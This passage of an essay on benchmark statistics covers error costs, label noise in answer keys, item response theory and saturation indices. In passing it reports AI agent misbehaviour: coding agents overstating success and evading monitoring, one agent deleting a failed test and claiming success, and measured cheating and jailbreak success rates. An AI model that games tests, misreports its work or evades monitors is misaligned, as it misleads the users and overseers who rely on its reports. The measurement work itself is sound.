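Accuracy counts all errors equally, however much harm they cause. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. It classes 79% as negligible or minor, 17.1% as significant, and 3.4% (121 reports) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If a minor incident cost $10, a significant one $100 and a severe one $10,000, the severe incidents would make up 94% of the total cost. The reports are unverified, and people probably post more often about spectacular failures, but even with a tenth as many severe incidents, they would make up more than 60%.

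At the same invented prices, a single severe error can cancel B's advantage for a day. If fixing an ordinary error takes $0.50 of a clerk's time, the 20,000 errors that B avoids each day are worth $10,000. The benchmark would hardly show which model makes more severe errors. Even if B made none on the 50,000 questions, its true rate could still be as high as 0.006% by the rule of three, or 600 severe errors a day at ten million queries.

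Some serious errors look like successes. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success in around 2% of them, and of evading monitoring in another 2% or so. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the set, an error that someone who fixes only visible mistakes would miss.

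### Failure rates near zero

A failure rate near zero is equivalent to an accuracy near 100%. Gaps between such rates are small in percentage points but large as ratios, as in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs without | Chance of at least one cheat in 20 runs |
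|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 99.2% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 95.9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 92.0% | 81% |

The last column assumes that runs are independent and that the user's tasks are as tempting as Gray Swan's. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same rate as Opus 5.5.

A tenfold ratio is impressive only if it comes from enough runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but does not give the number of variants. Gray Swan must have done more than 125 runs, the total for one variant per scenario. With 125 runs, Astra's 0.8% would be a single cheat, but Opus's 4.1% could not occur because rates would move in steps of 0.8 points.

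The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about what 140 independent runs would give. If each model had 140 such runs, Astra would have cheated about once, Opus 6 times and Neon 11 times. An exact test for separate samples then gives p of about 0.005 for Astra against Neon, 0.12 for Astra against Opus, and 0.3 for Opus against Neon. This is fairly good evidence that Astra cheats less than Neon, but the other two gaps could be noise. Gray Swan tested 20 models, and even a p of 0.005 would not be significant after correcting for all 190 pairs. Comparing the models scenario by scenario might be more sensitive, because they faced the same scenarios.

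The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4.0%, and so does an agent that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A user could keep the first agent away from the kind of task in which it cheats.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published cheating rates for older models on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 475 runs for each model. Mythos Preview therefore cheated in 37 runs and GPT-5.4 in 67, a difference with a p-value of about 0.002 if the runs are independent. The difference between the two lowest rates, 7.8% and 9.1%, is not statistically significant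 (p = 0.5).

AISI used a language model to detect cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds, since this monitor may miss cases. When rates are close to zero, false alarms are a bigger problem than missed cases. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest runs, a model that never cheats would have a measured rate of 0.5%, more than half of Astra's.

Small failure rates also add up over repeated attempts. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Over 50 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 69% chance against Sol. According to Faisal, Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the true chances may be higher.

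### When a better score changes nothing

The best-known evidence against caring about small gains comes from the travel site Booking.com. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) examined 23 comparisons between an existing model and a new one. The correlation between the new model's improvement in offline tests and the change in a business measure in a randomised trial with customers was −0.1, with a 90% interval from −0.45 to 0.27. With so few comparisons, a weak positive link remains possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

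A more accurate model may not produce more business value. Some business problems offer limited value, and once a model has captured it, better predictions add nothing. A model can also become very good at predicting a stand-in for the real goal, such as clicks when the company wants bookings, much as a coding agent can pass a benchmark's tests with code that maintainers would reject. Customers may find it unsettling when a site predicts their behavior too well. As models improve, a new model and the one it replaces also give different predictions for fewer customers, so fewer people experience any change.

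That last effect would make B's lead very hard to detect in an ordinary trial. Suppose 5% of customers buy, and getting a right answer instead of a wrong one raises a customer's chance of buying by 10 points. Switching from A to B would then raise sales by 0.02 points, and a trial would need about 19 million customers per model to detect this with 80% power. If the company ran both models for every customer and compared only the 1% for whom one model was right and the other wrong, the trial would need about 190,000 customers per model. A smaller trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that accuracy has no value.

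Booking.com's models influenced customers' choices, and many other things can affect whether a better prediction leads to a sale. A company that pays a clerk to fix each wrong form saves money with every error its model avoids, so the Booking.com result hardly applies to it.

### A break-even gap for A and B

B is worth buying if its lead exceeds

break-even gap = (extra price per query + switching cost / number of queries) / cost per error

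Suppose the company with ten million forms a day pays $0.50 to fix an error, and B costs $0.0006 more per query than A. Switching costs $36,500, which the company wants to recover within a year. Spread over that year's 3.65 billion queries, this cost adds $0.00001 to each, bringing the extra cost per query to $0.00061. The break-even gap is 0.00061/0.50, or 0.122 points.

B's measured lead of 0.2 points is above the break-even point and would earn the company about $3,900 a day. The 95% interval for the lead corresponds to a range from a loss of about $500 a day to a gain of about $8,300. If all leads were equally likely beforehand, the probability that B pays for itself is about 96%.

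Query volume affects the break-even lead only through the switching cost. At these prices, a lead of 0.2 points breaks even at 250,000 queries a day. A firm with 1,000 queries a day would need a lead of 20 points, which is ten times A's error rate, so no model could recover the switching cost within a year through accuracy alone.

The cost per error needs a more careful estimate than the accuracy. The formula assumes that A's and B's errors cost the same on average, but if B's cost $0.522 each instead of $0.50, the company would lose money by switching. That could happen if clerks took about 4% longer to correct each of B's errors, so the company should time them on a sample of each model's errors before it signs.

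## How do wrong answer keys lower the ceiling?

If a share e of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly still scores only 1 − e, which is the noise ceiling. For a key with 600 mistakes in 50,000 questions, the ceiling is 98.8%. Mistakes in the key usually distort the relative error reduction. They can also reverse the order of two models, but only if one model gives the key's wrong answers more often than the other.

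### Mistakes at random

Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, a model's true accuracy is p, and the key is wrong on a share e of the questions, regardless of whether the model is right. The model earns a mark if it and the key are both right, and also if both are wrong, because with only two possible answers they then agree. This gives

observed score = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

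The lone e is the same for every model and cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so

observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If 1% of the key is wrong, the observed gap is 98% of the true gap, and if 10% is wrong, it is 80%. At 50%, the observed gap is zero because the key is no better than a coin toss.

If 1% of the key were wrong in this way, the true accuracies of A and B would be 98.98% and 99.18%. The gap would still be about 0.2 points, as measured. But A's true error rate would be 1.02% and B's 0.82%, so B would make 20% fewer errors than A, twice the measured 10%.

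Toner and Storkey (2024) give the general formula for c possible answers in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, which studies whether flawed labels can show when to stop training an image classifier. If a mistaken key is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers, the gap is multiplied by 1 − ce/(c − 1). The models stay in the same order as long as e is below (c − 1)/c, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 75% for questions with four options.

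Random mistakes in the answer key also make a gap between two models harder to detect. On a yes-or-no question where the models disagree, a wrong key gives the mark to the wrong model. This shrinks the better model's lead without changing the number of questions on which the two disagree. If a fraction e of the key is wrong, a tester therefore needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many questions. That is 4% more when 1% of the key is wrong, and 56% more when 10% is.

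### Mistakes in particular places

Real mistakes are spread unevenly, and their effect depends on how the models answered the affected questions. If the questions are yes-or-no, correcting the key for one of them reverses both models' marks on it. The table shows what happens to A and B when the mistakes fall in different places.

| Where the key is wrong | A's errors | B's errors | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
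|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1,000 | 900 | B ahead by 0.20 points | B makes 10% fewer errors |
| 600 of the 700 questions both missed | 400 | 300 | B ahead by 0.20 points | B makes 25% fewer errors |
| 500 of the 48,800 questions both "got right" | 1,500 | 1,400 | B ahead by 0.20 points | B makes 7% fewer errors |
| 60 of the 300 questions only B "got right" | 940 | 960 | A ahead by 0.04 points | A makes 2% fewer errors |

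In the second row, removing the 600 questions instead of correcting them would give the same error counts. The discordant questions still split 300 to 200, so McNemar's test gives the same p-value, but the 95% interval for the relative error reduction moves from 6–14% to 15–34%. The two ranges don't overlap, so here the flawed key affects the estimate more than the chance selection of benchmark questions does.

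In the last row, 60 mistakes put A ahead, and 51 would be enough, which is 0.1% of the benchmark. But the mistakes have to fall mostly on questions B won. If the key were wrong at the same rate on the 300 questions B won and the 200 A won, B would stay ahead until the key was wrong on more than half of them, as the formula for random mistakes predicts.

A more general formula covers any number of possible answers. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, g a model's accuracy on the correctly keyed questions, and h the share of wrongly keyed questions on which it gives the key's wrong answer. The model's score is (1 − e)g + eh. Suppose model B leads model A by 0.2 points on the correctly keyed questions. If 1% of the key is wrong, A's h must be about 20 points higher than B's for their scores to tie. If 12% is wrong, a difference of 1.5 points is enough. Small leads on badly labelled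 benchmarks are therefore the easiest to reverse.

### Older audits

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm compared the labels with a trained model's predictions and flagged likely mistakes. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest sets, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. The workers confirmed about half of the flags. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for doodles. ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, had 2,916 wrong labels, or 5.8%.

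The ranking of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed when Northcutt and colleagues removed the labelling mistakes. Large changes appeared only among the 1,428 images that had a wrong label and a clear replacement. On these, the small model ResNet-18 came last by the original labels and first by the corrected ones, while the much larger NASNet fell from first to 29th. The team then simulated noisier test sets by deleting correctly labelled images at random. When the share of originally mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

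That reversal is a projection for noisier data, and ResNet-50 remains ahead on ImageNet itself. The method may also have exaggerated the reversal. ResNet-50's predictions determined which ImageNet labels were flagged, and ResNet-50 also suggested the replacements, which could favour similar models such as ResNet-18 over NASNet.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts examined 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The paper estimates that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is flawed, but it found flaws in 57 of the 100 virology questions. It reports that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology once the flawed questions were excluded, but the two ranks come from lists of different lengths. Among the ten models the paper compares, Llama rose from eighth to joint first. The best and worst of the ten were only about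 three answers apart on the 43 sound questions, so this is weak evidence that the order changed.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) studied benchmarks that many people considered solved because leading models had nearly mastered them and the remaining errors seemed to come from the answer key. They gave questions from fifteen benchmarks to several models and inspected every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected wrong answers and deleted questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as a farm problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. They call the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks.

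Correcting for flaws in SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3, so the flaws had caused 77% of the errors. The share was 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and only 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to. The answer key therefore does little to explain many of the remaining errors. The search for flaws could not find questions on which every model agreed with a wrong key, so the count of flaws is a lower bound.

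### Questions that every model misses

An answer key is most suspect on the items that every model gets wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 50,000 ImageNet images from scratch with trained annotators and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new labels to examine the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all images.

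*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar figure for medical questions. On 94 questions, all twelve models were marked wrong and at least eight of them gave the same answer. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every objection. The objection stood for 59 of the 94 questions (63%). No human expert checked the verdicts.

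The invented example, in which the key is wrong on 600 of the 700 shared misses, is more extreme than either result. If the key were wrong on 61% of them, or 427, A would have 573 errors and B would have 473, which is 17% fewer.

Scores that look low can also be close to a benchmark's ceiling. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six current physics benchmarks. The physicists blamed the question or its reference answer in 194 cases, the automatic grading in 95, and the model in only 19. One of the benchmarks consisted of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects, and the physicists rejected 86 of them. If a correct model never matched a flawed key, the noise ceiling was at most 57%, not far above the 47.3% that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had scored.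 On the remaining 116 questions, it scored 78.7%.

The corrected score is probably somewhat too high because, on this benchmark, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Deleting the flawed ones therefore removed only questions it had failed, and any flawed questions on which it had matched the key stayed in. This selection may also explain why its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.25 to 3.0 points.

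### Scores above the noise ceiling

A model can exceed the noise ceiling only by reproducing some of the answer key's mistakes. If the key has 600 mistakes, a model that scores 99.2% has reproduced at least 200 of them, and it would rank above a model that answered every question correctly.

The model may have memorised the answers because the benchmark was in its training data, or it may have learned the answer key's patterns from other data labelled the same way. Flawed tests and leaked solutions create similar problems on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark.

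The ceiling may also be higher than the count of flawed questions implies. Vendrow and colleagues found flaws in 27 of 300 GSM8K questions, which would put the ceiling at 91%, yet the average model scored almost 97%. Cleaning the benchmark removed only about five errors per model, so the average model had given the expected answer to roughly 22 of the 27. Models may have memorised some answers, but they can often guess the obvious intended answer to an ambiguous question, so only questions with a plainly wrong key lower the ceiling by their full share of the score.

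Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, models did about as well on flawed MMLU questions as on sound ones, or better, and took this as possible evidence of memorisation. The same doubt applies here, since their flawed questions include unclear ones, on which a match with the key is less surprising.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions to estimate how the chance of matching each question's key changes with a model's general ability. Stronger models match the key more often on correctly labelled questions, but often match it less on mislabelled ones. A separate check by language models classed 95% of the 200 questions with the clearest reversal as mislabelled. One reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with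 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect either leaked benchmark data or too much tuning towards the benchmark, and note that the answers alone can't distinguish the two.

Image classifiers show signs of having learned quirks in the answer key. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels and found that recent models' gains were much smaller on them than on the original ones. Guo rescored the best of 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, and accepted only objects that annotators had found in the picture. Of the model's answers previously marked correct, 13% became wrong because they named objects that weren't there.

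Testers usually can't check whether a score is above the ceiling, because they don't know where the ceiling is. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note that reliable estimates of it are rare and use the highest observed score instead. No model can exceed a ceiling defined this way, so comparing scores with it can't reveal memorised answers.

### When the order survives

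Many benchmark users accept that answer keys contain mistakes but argue that these lower all models' scores alike, so the ranking still holds. The audits largely support this argument. In the medical audit, removing 125 flawed questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the order of the twelve models only by separating two that had been tied. Guo's corrections to ImageNet-Hard moved the top ten models by at most two places.

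*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent correction of a question-and-answer benchmark, reached a similar result. Experts reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Seven models gained 7.8 to 11.5 points, and their order stayed the same apart from a broken tie. On the questions with a repaired text or answer, however, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. The flaws affected some models more than others, but not by enough to reverse gaps of several points on the whole test.

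This defence is weaker for models trained on different data. On ImageNet's new labels, Volkov and colleagues found that accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for classifiers trained on ImageNet and by 5–6% for general-purpose language models that can read images. Part of the rise occurs because the new labels accept any of several objects in a picture. Even so, the old labels disadvantaged the language models by about four points relative to the classifiers.

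It also fails when an automatic grader gives more credit to one style of answer. On PHYBench, one of the six physics benchmarks, the grader gave no credit for a correct formula written in a different but equivalent form. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of three models with 46.5%, and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked last with 26.5%. After Ansari and colleagues fixed the grading and removed flawed questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 90.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.9%, which is a tie on 87 questions.

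Near the ceiling, the gaps between models are often smaller than these distortions, so testers need to check a ranking directly. Two models that give the same answer to a question get the same mark even if the key is wrong. To find out whether B is really ahead of A, a tester has to check the key only for questions the two models answered differently. These are the 500 discordant questions and any of the 700 shared misses on which the models gave different wrong answers, at most 1,200 of the 50,000.

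## When does a benchmark stop telling the best models apart?

A benchmark stops telling the best models apart when the gaps between them shrink below the smallest gap it can reliably detect. This can happen at any score, but it is most likely near the ceiling, because every leading model answers nearly all the questions correctly there, and those questions can't separate them.

### An exam that is too easy for its class

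Item response theory, a branch of testing theory that analyses answers to single questions instead of total marks, explains why. It places test takers and questions on one scale, so that each taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In the simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, the probability of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty therefore has an even chance of answering correctly. Researchers also apply the theory to AI. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), for example, treats language models as the test takers and benchmark questions as the exam.

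An answer reveals most about ability when it is hardest to predict. In Rasch's model, the Fisher information, which measures how much one answer reveals, is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 100%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows this peak for questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short texts. Adding up the information from all questions at each level of ability gives the test's information curve. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information at that level.

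Suppose three students with abilities of 3, 4 and 5 take an exam of 100 questions, all of difficulty 0. The table compares this exam with one of difficulty 4, which suits these students.

| Ability | Expected mark, easy exam | Standard error of ability | Expected mark, suitable exam | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3 | 0.47 | 26.9 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 0.75 | 50.0 | 0.20 |
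| 5 | 99.3 | 1.23 | 73.1 | 0.23 |

The student with ability 4 matches or beats the student with ability 5 about 35% of the time on the easy exam, but less than 0.1% of the time on the suitable exam. The best student has a 51% chance of a perfect mark on the easy exam, and a perfect mark sets no upper limit on ability, because any higher ability would make that mark even more likely.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that small gaps are easier to detect near the ceiling. That finding concerned gaps in accuracy. If two models differ in ability by a small amount δ, their accuracies differ by only about δ × p(1 − p), and for n questions of equal difficulty the test statistic is

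z = δ × √(n × p(1 − p) / 2)

At 98% accuracy, p(1 − p) is about a thirteenth of its value at 50%, so a tester needs about 13 times as many questions to detect the same difference in ability.

### Models A and B on harder questions

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which is one reason why A and B share 700 errors. We can still use Rasch's model to estimate the difference in their abilities. If exactly one of them answers a question correctly, the probability that it is B is e^θB / (e^θA + e^θB), whatever the question's difficulty. B alone was correct on 300 questions and A alone on 200, so the estimate of e^(θB − θA) is 300/200 = 1.5, and the estimated difference in ability is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. McNemar's test uses the same 500 questions and in effect tests whether the two abilities are equal.

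On questions with a difficulty halfway between their abilities, A would be right 45% of the time and B 55%. Exactly one model would be right on about half of the questions instead of 1%, and about 380 questions would be enough to detect B's lead with 80% power, compared with 19,600 on the existing benchmark.

This calculation assumes that B's advantage carries over to harder questions, which may be false. Under Rasch's model, if B is better than A, B is more likely to answer every question correctly. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions* notes that models also differ systematically in which questions they do well on, and adds a term for how well each model suits each question. If A and B have different strengths, either could do better on a set of hard questions.

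More elaborate versions of the theory add parameters for each question. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits three versions to benchmark results, the fullest of which is

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong from weak models, and c is the chance that even a very weak model gets it right, for example by guessing. When c = 0, the information is a² × p(1 − p), so a question with higher discrimination gives more information. But even a highly discriminating question gives little information when it is far too easy, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

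Estimates of discrimination can also be unreliable because benchmarks test few models on many questions, whereas school exams have thousands of test takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) selected the 25 most discriminating questions from each of several safety benchmarks, then estimated their discrimination again on a different split of the data. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, the new estimates were 28% and 38% of the originals, respectively. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards the average raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

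*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 tasks that each combine several mental skills, uses the theory to check for saturation. Its strongest model configuration has an ability of about 1.63, and many questions have a higher difficulty, so better models could still score higher. The check works only if those questions are sound, since a wrong answer key also makes a question look very difficult.

### Saturation and stagnation

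Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnant.

The difference matters because stagnation can end. If the best models cluster at 60%, a better kind of model may pull ahead, and the benchmark will separate models again. At 99% there is little room for that. A cluster well below 100% can also mean that the highest achievable score is itself below 100%, because of wrong answer keys or flawed tests like those that auditors found in SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two states are hard to tell apart.

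### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number. Let s₁ be the best score on a leaderboard, s₅ the fifth best, and m the number of questions that the formula counts. Then

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models, measured in standard errors. If they tie, R is 0 and the index S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. The paper sorts values of S into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

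By default, m is the square root of the number of questions. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and using the full count would make the standard errors of the largest ones tiny. The choice of m can change S a lot. Suppose the best model scores 98% and the fifth 97% on 500 questions. By default, m is about 22, so the standard error is 4.7 points, R is 0.21 and S is 0.955, or "very high". With all 500 questions, the standard error is 0.99 points, R is 1.01 and S is 0.36, or "moderate".

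The difference is even greater for models A and B. If B were first and A fifth on the 50,000 questions, the index would be 0.98 by default and 0.005 with the full count. An index of 0.98 means the benchmark has almost no power to separate the top models, while 0.005 means it separates them well.

The paper gives details for five real benchmarks. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with the full count.

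| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index by default | Index with full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

With the default, the index counts some substantial gaps as noise. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, R is 0.78, so the 6.7-point gap is smaller than one standard error. The paper nevertheless describes this gap as larger than the uncertainty. With the full count, R is 4.2, and the gap is clearly significant.

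The bin names can also mislead, because a benchmark in the "low" or "moderate" bin may still have top models that the formula can't tell apart. A gap is significant at the usual threshold when R exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to an index below about 0.02. MATH-500 has a "low" index with the full count, yet its gap is only 1.4 standard errors. The formula also treats the models as if they had answered separate questions, which overstates the noise when they share many errors.

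Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the settings. They used a correlation to compare the order of the 60 benchmarks under two settings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical.

| Change from the default | Correlation of the order | Benchmarks that stay in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
| Compare first with third instead of fifth | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Ignore the number of questions | 0.88 | 23.3% |
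| Use the full number of questions | 0.92 | 18.3% |

They conclude that the order of the benchmarks is stable, and the correlations support this. But 49 of the 60 benchmarks move to another bin when the full count is used. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their top models cluster, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

The index also doesn't test the definition's second condition, nearness to the ceiling, because it treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has a higher index than MATH-500 even though LiveBench's leaders score around 79%, and the paper attributes this to stagnation. Majumdar applied the index to four types of task and found the same mismatch. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation had nearly perfect top scores, but on most writing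 benchmarks the leaders clustered well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that writing has a lower ceiling because quality depends partly on taste. The index alone can't distinguish a lower ceiling from a temporary plateau.

### What 60 benchmarks show

By the default index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. A larger question count always lowers the index, so using the full count could only reduce these figures. The scores come from public leaderboards, some of which omit recent models.

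Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, even when they analysed all the properties together. The formula for the index produces part of this result. When models score 98% and 97%, the default index falls from 0.955 on 500 questions to 0.63 on 50,000, although the gap in scores is the same. The advice to use more questions is still sound.

A high saturation index was more common among benchmarks older than 60 months (54.5%) than among those released in the previous 24 months (42.9%), but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Age and size were the two most consistent factors in the joint analysis. After the researchers allowed for age, saturation was not significantly linked to how often other papers cited a benchmark.

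Age also complicates other comparisons. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with known flaws were more saturated, but also about 21 months older. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Benchmarks with free-form answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

The study includes too few private test sets to show that secrecy makes no difference to saturation. Many developers keep questions secret so that models can't train on them, and the study concludes that this doesn't delay saturation. But only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been highly saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, an exact test of the two shares would give p = 0.11.

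### Three benchmarks that models outgrew

MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, shows how quickly the best models can approach a benchmark's maximum score. The best model in the original 2021 paper scored 6.9%. In the study's data, which include models from 2025, the top five scored 99.2%, 99.0%, 98.3%, 98.2% and 98.2%. The first and fifth models are five questions apart. The exact McNemar test requires a net lead of at least six for significance, so no pattern of answers could make this gap significant.

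HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks from 2021, reaches this limit at an even lower score. A model needs a lead of at least six tasks (3.7% of the benchmark) to be significantly better than another, so no model can significantly beat one that solves 159 tasks (97.0%).

MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, has 14,042 questions, so it should separate models much better. If two models disagree on 14% of the questions, as Singh found for compressed models and their originals, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.9 points. MMLU's answer key sets a tighter limit, because if 6.49% of the questions are flawed, as Gema and colleagues estimated, the noise ceiling could be as low as 93.5%.

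### Do rankings survive when scores don't?

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that the ranking of models usually carries over from one data set to another, although their accuracies rarely do, even when the data sets are similar. One piece of evidence is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers made as different as possible from ImageNet, apart from its size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

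In the best-known test of this idea, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures as closely as they could to collect 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models barely changed.

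Gaps between models grew on the new images. Each one-point difference in accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. The two best models scored 98.4% and 98.1% on the original images and 95.5% and 93.9% on the new ones, so the gap between them grew from 0.3 points to 1.6. Item response theory predicts this when a test becomes harder for strong models. Recht and colleagues offer a similar possible explanation, in which a model's chance of success depends on its skill minus the image's difficulty.

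In the same data, the ranking at the top does not always hold on new test sets. This matters because a saturated benchmark could still be useful if it ordered the best models correctly, even with tiny gaps between them. The top four ImageNet models were two implementations each of two designs, and they scored within 0.4 points of one another on the original benchmark. The next table shows their results on two of the new test sets. The "matched" set has images that crowd workers recognised about as often as the original ones, and the "clearer" set has images that at least 70% of them recognised.

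| Model | Original score | Matched set | Place | Clearer set | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, TensorFlow | 82.9% | 72.2% | 3rd | 80.2% | 2nd |
| PNASNet, PyTorch | 82.7% | 72.1% | 4th | 80.3% | 1st |
| NASNet, TensorFlow | 82.7% | 72.2% | 2nd | 80.1% | 3rd |
| NASNet, PyTorch | 82.5% | 72.2% | 1st | 80.0% | 4th |

The last of the four came first on one new set and last of the four again on the other, but all four stayed ahead of the fifth model, which had been 1.2 points behind them. On CIFAR-10, the models in places 5 to 10 had scored between 96.9% and 97.3%, and all six changed places. The five weakest models, which had scored between 83.3% and 88.5%, kept theirs. A small gap doesn't always lead to a reversal, but readers can't know beforehand which ones will. On the matched set, the next five ImageNet models kept their order with gaps as small as 0.1 points, but on the clearer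 set the seventh and eighth swapped places and the ninth fell to eleventh.

The number of questions matters as much as the gap between the scores. If testers drew another 50,000 similar questions, B would almost certainly lead A again. On a new set of only 500, B would lead about 59% of the time, the models would tie about 17% of the time, and A would lead about 24% of the time.

The argument also has limits unrelated to the size of gaps. Hardt warns that the stability of older rankings does not extend to today's language model benchmarks, many of which combine scores from numerous tasks into one ranking. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the best ones. Developers also train their models on different text from the internet, so a weaker model may do better because it saw more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving each model the same extra training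 on the task before comparing them. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable.

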